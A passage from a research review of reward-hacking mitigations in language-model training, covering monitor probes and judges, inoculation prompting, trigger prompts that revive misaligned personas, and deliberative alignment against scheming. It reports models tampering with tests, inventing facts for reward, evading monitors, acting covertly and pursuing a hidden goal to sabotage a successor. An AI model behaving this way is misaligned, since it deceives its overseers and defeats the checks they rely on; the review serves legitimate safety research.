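The researchers continued all ten easy runs to 800 steps to check whether the easier problems had only delayed the hacking. The average hacking rate and performance barely changed, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some of the hacking, at least in this environment.

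Wu and Tang tested the same idea without changing the problems. They limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. Both of their models started hacking sooner when the limit was lower. This is good evidence that hacking depends on how much reward the model can earn from correct answers, not on some other property of hard problems.

In *SimHack*, starting with easy problems tended to make hacking begin earlier, so mixing them in throughout training seems safer.

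Difficulty is an obvious setting for a search to vary because it is simple to control and affects every arm. But two mitigations tested at different difficulties can't be ranked, because there is less hacking to prevent on easy problems.

### Medical questions and biographies

Wong and colleagues then tried to improve on the naive monitors in their other two environments. They made the monitors flag more answers and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and switched from penalties to screening when the monitor was a probe.

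In the medical environment, the naive probe had no effect on how often the model sided with mistaken patients, and the naive judge had some effect. The improved probe reduced the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, but lowered medical accuracy by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced the hacking rate by 23.2 points without lowering accuracy. Both improved monitors brought hacking down to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

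The probe's success is odd because, at the chosen threshold, it caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of honest answers. Dropping that many answers may have changed the training in other ways, and the easier questions also helped. Another arm that drops the same share of answers at random would show how much of the improvement came from the probe.

In the third environment, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward adds up three scores between 0 and 1. Correctness is the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supports, detail is the number of claims up to a maximum of 15, and quality is a judge's rating of the writing. The reward also includes a deduction for very simple text. The loophole comes only from counting detail double. A detailed and accurate biography would still earn the most, but the model learned to invent facts.

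| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With the loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Naive judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Naive probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge eliminated hacking, a reduction of 86.2 points, although the biographies were still less accurate than those of the model trained without the loophole. Eliminating hacking required both the lower threshold and the more capable judge. The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points and left scores close to those without a monitor. It caught 68% of hacks in the data used to set it up, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking rapidly increased. The easier biographies and the switch to screening made the probe's results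 slightly worse.

The overall score in this environment is misleading. With the three parts weighted equally, the model that invented facts scored 1.46 and the model trained with the improved judge scored 1.25. A search that measured performance by this total would rank the model that hacks higher. The search needs the separate scores or a direct measure of invented facts.

The improved designs also relied partly on knowledge of the loophole, because the researchers set the thresholds for the medical and biography probes using labelled hacks from the same environments. A developer facing an unknown loophole wouldn't have such examples.

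### Why the two studies disagree

The main differences in the coding environment are as follows.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Data for the probe | Hacks from models trained on this and two related loopholes | Deception and flattery in unrelated tasks |
| Instructions to the judge | Included examples of tampering with tests | General description of reward hacking |
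| Probe penalty | No run learned to hack | Most runs learned to hack |
| Screening with perfect labels | 0.9% of answers hacked | 4 of 10 runs learned to hack |
| Real and simulated monitors | The probe beat a more accurate simulated monitor | Simulated monitors matched or beat more accurate real ones |
| Preferred use of a probe | Penalty | Screening |

The probe results most likely differ because of the data used to train each probe. The 2025 probe was trained on hacks written by models that had already discovered the loopholes. Its AUROC was 0.99, so it almost always ranked a hack above an honest answer. The naive 2026 probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and caught only 51% of hacks, while flagging nearly 10% of honest answers. By the formula above, hacking would earn more reward than answering honestly until the model solved about 59% of problems, far more than it ever did. This probe would have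 been too weak even if the model had never learned to evade it.

The 2026 study also includes a more direct test, in which the researchers trained another probe on hacks from three of their own unmonitored runs and used it as a penalty. The model did not learn to hack in any run that repeated those three seeds, and the probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds. That looks much like the 2025 result. With the new seeds, however, the model showed clear signs of learning to escape the probe.

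This comparison has a flaw. According to the paper's appendix, these runs used the medium set of problems, where hacking may be less common anyway. (The reason given there would fit the hard set better, so this may be a slip.)

Run length probably doesn't explain the probe's failure. In Wong and colleagues' plot of training against the naive probe, hacking takes over within the first 200 steps. Run length could matter more for screening with perfect labels. In the 2025 runs, attempts to replace the tests persisted and hacking was slowly rising, so another 200 steps might have led to the failures seen in 2026.

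Chance could also explain the screening results. If four in ten runs fail, three runs in a row will all succeed about 22% of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the probe penalty. If at least half of the runs fail, three in a row will all succeed at most 12.5% of the time, but three successes are still too few to show that a method is reliable.

The two probes also had different designs, but this seems unlikely to have favoured the 2025 probe. It used logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, and in early experiments for the 2026 paper, models evaded such classifiers more easily than they evaded the design the paper eventually used.

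The preference shifted from penalties to screening partly because the goal changed. In the 2025 study, penalties stopped more hacking because they make hacking lose reward, whereas screening only ignores it. The 2026 study also tested whether the monitor still works after training. Screening gives the model less information about what the monitor flags, and probes remained more effective with screening than with penalties. The model could still hack in ways the probe had missed from the start, so the researchers combine screening with a low threshold. They found no benefit from screening with judges, so the advice to screen applies only to probes, and the biography results make even that uncertain.

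Nobody has yet varied these differences one at a time. Testing both kinds of probe data, each with a penalty and with screening, would require 40 runs, ten seeds for each of the four combinations. At the 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run that Wong and colleagues report, the experiment would use 320 to 480 GPU-hours, a small fraction of what the 2026 study used.

The project's claims have also changed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop abstract about the coding and medical environments, reports that the best mitigations caused no significant increase in hacking and matched the performance of training without the loophole. In a later workshop abstract, Wong and colleagues say that improved monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November 2026 version claims only that some mitigations returned hacking to its level before training. It also reports that no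 method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, although the improved judge came close on the medical questions.

### One small model and three known loopholes

Every run in both studies used Qwen3-4B, and other models may learn to hack at very different speeds. EleutherAI tested 26 kinds of exploit on about 750 coding problems. After fine-tuning on some of these exploits, models from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family became much more likely to use the others. Qwen 3 models did so only when explicitly asked to hack. A mitigation that limits Qwen3-4B's use of a single loophole might therefore be less effective in a model that generalizes from one exploit to others. Larger models may also find subtler ways around a monitor.

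The researchers turned off written reasoning to save compute, so the monitors saw only the final answer or the activations behind it. Most frontier models now reason at length before they answer, which gives a monitor more to read but also gives the model more opportunity to predict what the monitor will flag. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

The researchers also knew each loophole in advance and could label every hack automatically. This made possible the perfect monitor, the simulated monitors and most of the measurements. Wu and Tang point out that knowing the loophole in the coding environment also allows an easier solution, which is to stop the model from changing the tests. Monitors matter most for loopholes that developers haven't found, where there are no labels for training a probe or setting a threshold.

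## Inoculation prompting and deliberative alignment tested in new settings

Inoculation prompting gave only inconsistent protection in the coding environment that Wong, Engels and Nanda built, though its first published results were much better. Deliberative alignment also had good early results, and later work found weaknesses in it too. If a later study changed the training, the mitigation may have stopped working. If it changed only the test, the weakness was probably there from the start and the earlier tests missed it.

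### Asking for the hack during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming answers that pass only the one visible test. In one example, a function that should find a number's smallest prime divisor always returns 2, which passes because the test uses the number 10. They added a sentence to each training prompt asking for code that passes the given test but fails on anything else, then tested the models without that sentence.

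*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same short title, suggests why this helps. Training changes a model most when the model was unlikely to give the training answer. Prompting the model to use the hack makes the hack likely, so training changes the model less, and less of that change spreads to ordinary prompts.

The simplest case is a model that either hacks, with probability $p$, or answers honestly. Fine-tuning on hacked answers raises $\log p$. If $z$ is the log of the odds of hacking, the strength of the push is

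$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

A model that hacks 1% of the time gets a push of 0.99. If the prompt raises that to 90%, the push is only 0.1. (Real models choose among thousands of words at each step, so this is only a sketch.)

Several results fit the explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that drew out the most bad behaviour before training usually protected best when used during training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. After Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against speaking Spanish. A similar attempt with an assistant called Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

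The fifth case in the work by Wichers and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation as well. It used Qwen 2 base, a model without instruction training, and none of the prompts made it hack before fine-tuning. The prompts therefore probably didn't make the hacks much less surprising, yet they still reduced hacking. The model may have learned to follow the instruction early in fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't test this.

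### The first results

Both papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from fixed example answers. Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of unwanted behaviour: writing hacked programs, relying on a misleading shortcut in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong maths, and writing insulting replies on Reddit. Suitable prompts reduced all four with little loss of the intended skill. In the programming test, the model solved more problems after fine-tuning than before with two of the four prompts, even though every training answer was a hack.

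Small changes to the training could undo the benefit. On the maths task, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the prompt much less effective. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) was "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but answered in English.

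They also tested inoculation against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment for datasets of insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, so inoculation succeeded only if failure is measured as broad misalignment.

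The most important result comes from reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025). *Conditional misalignment* reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in those experiments, and that Anthropic has started to use it when training Claude. When the researchers instead tried inoculation offline, by rewriting the prompts of finished episodes to permit hacking and fine-tuning a model on the result, the model still became misaligned, especially in tasks where it acted as an agent.

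### Ordinary prompts that bring the misbehaviour back

Tan and colleagues noticed early on that their inoculated models could still become broadly misaligned when the system prompt was "You write secure code".

*Conditional misalignment* followed this up by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code with eight seeds, using "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the system prompt in every example. It then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each, with no system prompt and with seven different ones. The controls were the original GPT-4.1 and a version fine-tuned on secure code.

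Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers from the inoculated models but not from either control. Rates were especially high with a prompt that encouraged the model to be blunt and politically incorrect, and they reached 31% across all the prompts. The controls show that training on insecure code caused the misalignment. But the comparison doesn't include models trained on insecure code without inoculation, so it can't show how much inoculation still helped under these prompts.

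Another experiment does have that arm. Its dataset hides 90 answers that match facts about Hitler's life, all in an unusual format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

With no system prompt, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% for some seeds and 90% for others.

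Inoculation failed outright in one of the ten models, and the researchers excluded that model from the later analysis. Excluding it is reasonable for studying triggers, but a search should count it as a failure. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to that one brought the persona back, so the first prompt may have been an unlucky choice.

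Two other mitigations had the same weakness. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them in the form of a Python string. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked much better, with a rate of 0.41% under the same system prompt.

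To approximate reinforcement learning more closely, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on its own answers. When the test included the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect.

Written reasoning also helped. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included another model's reasoning. The same data with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%, so much of the drop may have another cause. The models trained by MacDiarmid and colleagues learned from their own answers and reasoned throughout, which may be why inoculation worked better for them. None of the trigger experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of the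 weakness remains in Claude.

These failures appear when only the test changes, which makes them cheap to look for. A search can use the worst rate over a set of test prompts $P$ as its failure measure:

$$F = \max_{q \in P} F_q$$

$F_q$ is the rate of misbehaviour under prompt $q$. The set of prompts should include the inoculation prompt, its opposite, some rewordings, and prompts that share only its format. The model also has to be tested on the same prompts before training. As with environments, the worst result needs checking on models from fresh training runs.

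### Conditionalization

Conditionalization is when training ties a behaviour to some feature of the training prompts, so that the model shows the behaviour much more when that feature is present. Inoculation prompting relies on this to tie the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt. But any fixed prompt can do the same to everything the model learns, including behaviour the developers want to keep.

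This confounds the usual comparison. The ordinary arm sees similar prompts in training and testing, while the inoculated arm sees a special prompt in training that disappears in the test. Part of the measured benefit may come from that mismatch and have nothing to do with what the prompt asks for. A third arm, trained with a fixed but irrelevant prompt, separates the two:

$$F_{\text{none}} - F_{\text{inoc}} = (F_{\text{none}} - F_{\text{irr}}) + (F_{\text{irr}} - F_{\text{inoc}})$$

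Suppose the model misbehaves 40% of the time after ordinary training, 30% after training with an irrelevant prompt, and 10% after inoculation. Inoculation appears to reduce misbehavior by 30 percentage points, but 10 of those points come from the mismatch between the training and test prompts.

Both of the 2025 papers tested irrelevant prompts, which worked much less well than real inoculation prompts. Two of Tan's co-authors later repeated seven set-ups based on those papers, mostly with smaller models and one seed per condition, and got less favourable results. In most set-ups, an irrelevant sentence such as a fact about Venus also suppressed some of the behaviour the model would otherwise have shown. In the Spanish example, it increased that behaviour. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

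A prompt can also be too accurate. If it asks for exactly what the training answers contain, the model can already produce them and learns almost nothing. The unwanted behaviour stays low, but the model also learns little of the wanted skill. Measuring that skill in the same test would reveal this.

### Rephrased prompts and clean examples

If a fixed prompt causes the problem, varying its wording should help. In the same seven set-ups, thousands of rephrasings usually restored the wanted behaviour but often brought back the unwanted behaviour too. With insecure code, they removed the protection against emergent misalignment altogether.

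*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes stratified inoculation, which uses a small set of clean examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples are clean, but the model sees them more often, so they make up 25% of training. The clean examples get varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour, and all other examples get the inoculation prompt.

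They tested it in six set-ups with three seeds each. In every set-up, when prompts didn't request the unwanted behaviour, the models showed it less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the clean examples just as often with the inoculation prompt attached helped less, so the varied prompts matter. The unwanted behaviour was still more common than in models trained only on clean examples.

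Mistakenly labelling bad examples as clean greatly increased the unwanted behaviour, while mistakenly inoculating clean examples did little harm. In reinforcement learning, a monitor could select the clean answers, but every hack it missed would enter training under an ordinary prompt, which is the more harmful of the two mistakes.

Stratified inoculation doesn't stop a model from misbehaving under the inoculation prompt. To reduce this, the researchers replaced up to half of the bad answers under that prompt with clean ones. The unwanted behaviour fell roughly in proportion, so replacing half of the answers still left about half of it.

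### Inoculation before fine-tuning

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, intervene in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They add an invented word to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model, then train the model on about 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly in the mode this word names and well everywhere else. Later, they fine-tune the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice with the word in the system prompt, and test it without the word.

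The model gave risky advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a baseline with the same system prompts but no special midtraining. The word itself never appears in the tests below, but related English words brought back much of the bad behaviour.

| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
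| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before training on risky advice, the model misbehaved at rates of 0% and 2% under all four prompts, so the prompts alone didn't cause the misbehaviour. The method was also hard to transfer. It was not consistently effective in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter model. Using six times as many documents made it less effective.

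O'Brien and colleagues then compared their method with ordinary inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, using eight versions of the inoculation prompt. In one environment, a judge rewarded the model only for dangerous advice. Ordinary inoculation failed in at least one seed, where the model gave harmful answers even without the inoculation prompt. Midtraining on a mix of three kinds of bad behaviour kept misalignment near zero in every seed, but midtraining on any one of the three did not.

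This refutes the claim that inoculation always works. It is weaker evidence about normal training, because the environment gave the model no harmless way to earn reward. The other environment differed only in adding formatting instructions and giving half of the reward for following them, yet a different mitigation worked better there. In that environment, ordinary inoculation did better than midtraining. When the test questions also included formatting instructions, misalignment rose appreciably in the midtrained models but hardly at all after ordinary inoculation.

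### Teaching models not to scheme

The best-known test of deliberative alignment concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to be aligned. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company trained its models o3 and o4-mini to reason, before acting, about a short set of principles it had written. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to refuse if it can't comply.

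Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The training used a narrow set of environments in which the model had an incentive to break rules secretly. The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments, built separately by different researchers. They covered sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance, among other things. The tests measured covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task.

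| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| o3, covert actions | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini, covert actions | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The fall of about 97% for o3 is good evidence that the training generalized beyond its own environments. The chat result is much weaker, but it comes from conversations that more closely resemble real use. OpenAI measured it differently and warns against comparing the two directly. The remaining failures were rare but serious. Some models ignored the principles, others discussed them and acted covertly anyway, and a few invented new principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

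Models also recognised the tests more often after the training. The share of samples that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from o3's reasoning and rarer when they added them.

Stated recognition of a test can't explain most of the improvement, though. Even if every sample in which o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, that would account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points. Unstated recognition could explain more, but these experiments can't measure it.

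Apollo Research also reports an experiment in which researchers taught o4-mini a hidden goal, to sabotage its successor, before giving it the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, but when the researchers searched harder, they still found cases where the model acted on it. In a second experiment, they trained o4-mini further in skills such as coding after the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%.

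### Follow-ups in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* by Schoen and Nitishinskaya. They use "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. They compared a version of o3 from late in its capabilities training with the released version, which had also gone through OpenAI's alignment training, which is separate from the special anti-scheming training.

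The results differed sharply between tests. In a test where the model could falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In a quiz where a high score would block the model's deployment, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Even the improvement in the first test is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned better reasons for behaving well or may just have stopped writing down its old reasons.

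Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested deliberative alignment with different models. They taught six small open models to refuse harmful requests by training them on the reasoning of seven stronger ones. A larger or safer teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student. The students also kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. When they gave unsafe answers, their internal activations stayed closer to those of the original model.

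The researchers used this to choose among eight answers to the same request. Picking the one least like the original model reduced the success rate of attacks by 28 to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores on two tests of general ability by about 8% and 11%. This is another reason for a search to vary the base model.

*SIGMA* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model to reason about safety from a written specification. Turning off reasoning during testing made alignment worse on two or three of four benchmarks, though the model still did better than before the training.

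### What each study changed

Only two of these research groups changed the tasks or rewards of a reinforcement learning environment while testing one of the two mitigations.

| What changed | Studies |
|---|---|
| The training environment | Wong, Engels and Nanda: coding loophole; O'Brien and colleagues: reward for harmful advice |
| Another part of training | Wichers and colleagues: prompt wording and run length; MacDiarmid and colleagues: rewritten episodes; Apollo Research: hidden goal and later training; Pathmanathan and Huang: teacher and base model |
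| Only the test | *Conditional misalignment* and Dymkiewicz and colleagues: system prompts; O'Brien and colleagues: cues and formatting; OpenAI: new scenarios; *SIGMA*: no reasoning |

Both groups in the first row tested inoculation prompting. In the stress test of deliberative alignment, good behaviour carried over to many new situations after one kind of training. Neither company's account describes an experimental condition in which covert actions earned extra reward during that training, as invented facts did in the biography environment. If covert actions were rewarded this way, a model might learn to recite the principles and deceive anyway.

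## Comparing mitigations fairly

O'Brien and colleagues tested two mitigations in two environments, and a different one did better in each, so a comparison in either environment alone would have been misleading. Searching for environments adds to this problem, because the search selects for environments where some mitigation does badly.

### Environments found by attacking one mitigation

Suppose researchers search for environments where mitigation A fails, then test a newer mitigation, B, in the ones they find. B will probably look better even if the two are equally good, because the researchers searched only for A's weaknesses.

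Researchers can avoid this by attacking each mitigation separately and then testing every mitigation in all the environments found. The table gives invented hacking rates after training, averaged over the environments in each row.

| Environments found by attacking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 65% |

Each mitigation ranks last in its own row. B looks best in the first row, and A looks best in the other two. The rates on the diagonal, like those for any failure found by search, should come from fresh training runs.

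Two mitigations can be compared in the row of environments found by attacking the third. A beats B in the third row (40% to 50%), A beats C in the second (10% to 20%), and B beats C in the first (25% to 30%). This works only if the mitigations are different enough. If B and C are both monitor penalties, environments that fool C's monitor will probably fool B's too, which would make the third row unfair to B. A fourth row of environments sampled without attacking any mitigation would help.

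### Average, worst case and regret

Even with the full table, the winner depends on the scoring rule. Let $F(M,\theta)$ be the hacking rate with mitigation $M$ in row $\theta$. The average and the worst case are simply the mean and maximum of $F$ over the rows. Regret compares each mitigation with the best one in the same row:

$$\text{regret}(M) = \max_{\theta}\left[F(M,\theta) - \min_{M'} F(M',\theta)\right]$$

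| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 36.7% | 41.7% | 38.3% | A |
| Worst case | 60% | 50% | 65% | B |
| Largest regret | 35 points | 40 points | 25 points | C |

C has the worst single result but the smallest regret. Its 65% comes from environments where the best mitigation leaves 40%, so C is only 25 points worse than the best choice there.

Each rule has a weakness. The average depends on how many environments each search contributes. If the attack on A found 30 environments and the attacks on B and C found ten each, an average over all 50 would be 46% for A and 35% for both B and C, and A would drop from first place to last. The worst case depends on a single cell and tends to rise the longer a search runs.

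Regret depends on which other mitigations are in the table. Suppose someone adds a mitigation D that leaves 80% hacking in the first two rows but only 5% in the third. Nobody would choose D, but it raises C's largest regret to 60 points while A's stays at 35, so A now beats C.

Comparing mitigations by their worst case makes sense when a developer can't tolerate even one failure. The average over a random sample of real environments is probably more useful for choosing a default mitigation. Either way, researchers should publish the full table of results so that readers can apply their own rule.

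### Equal budgets and common arms

The attacks also need equal budgets. Suppose one environment in 20 exposes a serious failure, whichever mitigation is being tested. A search of 100 environments will almost certainly find such a failure, while a search of ten has only about a 40% chance. Each mitigation should therefore get the same number of training runs, the same starting archive and the same method for proposing environments. The comparison can still be unfair, because a search built around monitor errors may be poor at finding the prompts that defeat inoculation.

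Mitigations also need equal tuning. They have settings, such as the size of a penalty or the wording of a prompt, and researchers tend to spend more time tuning their own method than a rival's. Researchers could instead give every mitigation the same number of tuning trials, in environments outside the table, and then freeze the settings.

Results from different research groups are easier to compare when they use the same set of arms. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares its method with the same learning algorithm without the mitigation, an "oracle" trained on the true reward, and a frozen policy. All start from the same pretrained weights and use the same settings. The frozen policy is useful because some mitigations prevent hacking mainly by preventing learning. For language models, the equivalent arms are the untrained model and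 the two controls, with and without the loophole. It would also help if every group included the same simple, well-tuned mitigation, such as a fixed penalty.

Task performance belongs next to the hacking rate. In *Countdown-Code*, every intervention kept a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's hacking below 20%, but only two preserved its ability to do the task: penalties, and removing hacked examples before fine-tuning. One way to report this is the share of honest improvement that survives the mitigation:

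$$g = \frac{P_M - P_0}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_0}$$

$P_0$ is performance before training, $P_M$ is performance after training with the mitigation, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is performance after training without the loophole. If a model solves 20% of problems before training, 30% after loophole-free training and 27% with the mitigation, $g$ is 0.7.

No mitigation should use the detector that measures hacking during training. Otherwise, a model that learned to evade that detector would also evade the measurement.

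A full comparison takes a lot of compute. Testing three mitigations and two trained controls with ten seeds in each of 30 environments, ten from each of three searches, takes 1,500 runs. At 12 GPU-hours per run, that is 18,000 GPU-hours, not counting the searches themselves.

### How many training runs

In the coding environment with the replaceable tests, most runs ended with either very little hacking or a lot. What matters is then the share of runs that fail. If that share is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is

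$$(1-p)^n$$

A mitigation that fails 30% of the time has a 34% chance of showing no failures in three runs, and a 3% chance in ten. At 95% confidence, three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, and ten such runs with a rate as high as 26%.

Ranking two mitigations takes more runs. Suppose one fails in none of ten runs and the other in three. If the two were equally reliable, all three failures would fall on the same mitigation 21% of the time. With five failures instead of three, that would happen 3% of the time. To have a good chance of telling a 10% failure rate from a 30% one, researchers need about 60 runs per mitigation, and few studies have that many. *Steering RL Training*, with three seeds, favored using a probe for penalties, while Wong and colleagues, with ten, favored using one for screening, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

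An average hacking rate doesn't show how much the models differ. A rate of 24% across ten models could mean that all of them hack about a quarter of the time, or that seven never hack and three hack 80% of the time. In the second case, a developer who trains only one model would have a 30% chance of getting a model that hacks.

Researchers also have to decide how to spread their runs over environments. With $E$ environments and $n$ seeds in each, the standard error of the average hacking rate is

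$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{env}}^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{E\,n}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{env}}$ is the spread between environments and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ the spread between seeds. Suppose these are 30 and 40 percentage points and the budget is 60 runs. Six environments with ten seeds each give a standard error of about 13 points, while 60 environments with one seed each give about 6. More environments are better for estimating an average, but a claim about one particular environment still needs many seeds there.

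Using the same seeds in every arm removes some of the noise. In the runs by Wong and colleagues, the seed mainly changes the order of the training problems, so matching seeds gives each mitigation the same order. The seeds should be ones that nobody used to develop a mitigation, since a probe trained on hacks from three runs worked better on the seeds from those runs than on new ones.

### What happened in image classification

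Researchers who study image classifiers had a similar problem a few years earlier. In domain generalization, they train a classifier on several kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings, and test it on a kind it has never seen, such as cartoons. By 2020, they had dozens of algorithms for this, often tested on different datasets and tuned in different ways.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test suite with seven datasets. They ran nine algorithms in it, including ordinary training, which minimises errors on all the training images together. They tried 20 randomly chosen settings of each algorithm for each test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

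No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. With settings chosen on images held back from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and the best algorithm 67.2%. The researchers' version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect that a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning made the difference. If so, many earlier gains came from comparing new algorithms with weak baselines. They add that the same techniques might also have improved some of the rival algorithms.

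How researchers choose an algorithm's settings could matter more than which algorithm they use. In one dataset of coloured digits, the link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. When researchers chose settings without looking at the test domain, an algorithm called invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they used the test domain to choose settings, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. The algorithm outperformed ordinary training only when the tuning used information that a real user wouldn't have.

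Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete unless it comes with a method for choosing its settings. They also asked researchers to label results that used the test domain and to limit access to it. In their own study, they evaluated each algorithm on the test domain 20 times, once for each choice of settings.

These rules still leave gaps. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that researchers may have used test results to decide which range of settings to try. It also objects to choosing different settings for each test domain. The same objection applies to mitigations because a developer can't tune a penalty for an unknown loophole. A fair comparison should therefore use the same settings in every environment.

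### Mitigations tested on their developers' own tasks

Research on reward hacking looks a lot like domain generalization before DomainBed. One mitigation, prompt KL regularization, penalises a model for changing how it predicts the words of the prompt but does not constrain its answers. It is meant to stop training from changing how the model understands the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports hacking rates below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training gave up to 100%, with equal or better accuracy.

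Trusted-direction projection restricts the updates instead. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the main directions in which its parameters move. During reinforcement learning, they replace each update $G$ with

$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

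where the columns of $U$ are the clean directions and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the stronger ones. This removes any part of the update that points elsewhere.

The test of projection used one model with 3 billion parameters on maths problems with a loophole in the prompt. After two passes through the data, the true reward was 0.51 to 0.53 with projection, and 0.00 with either ordinary training or another mitigation, gradient regularization.

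That rival, gradient regularization, did much better in the paper that proposed it for reward hacking. It steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward, on the theory that sharp peaks are often errors in the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths, with a small language model as the judge. The trained model reached 67.8% accuracy with gradient regularization, 55.5% with a standard penalty for moving away from the original model, and 1.9% with neither.

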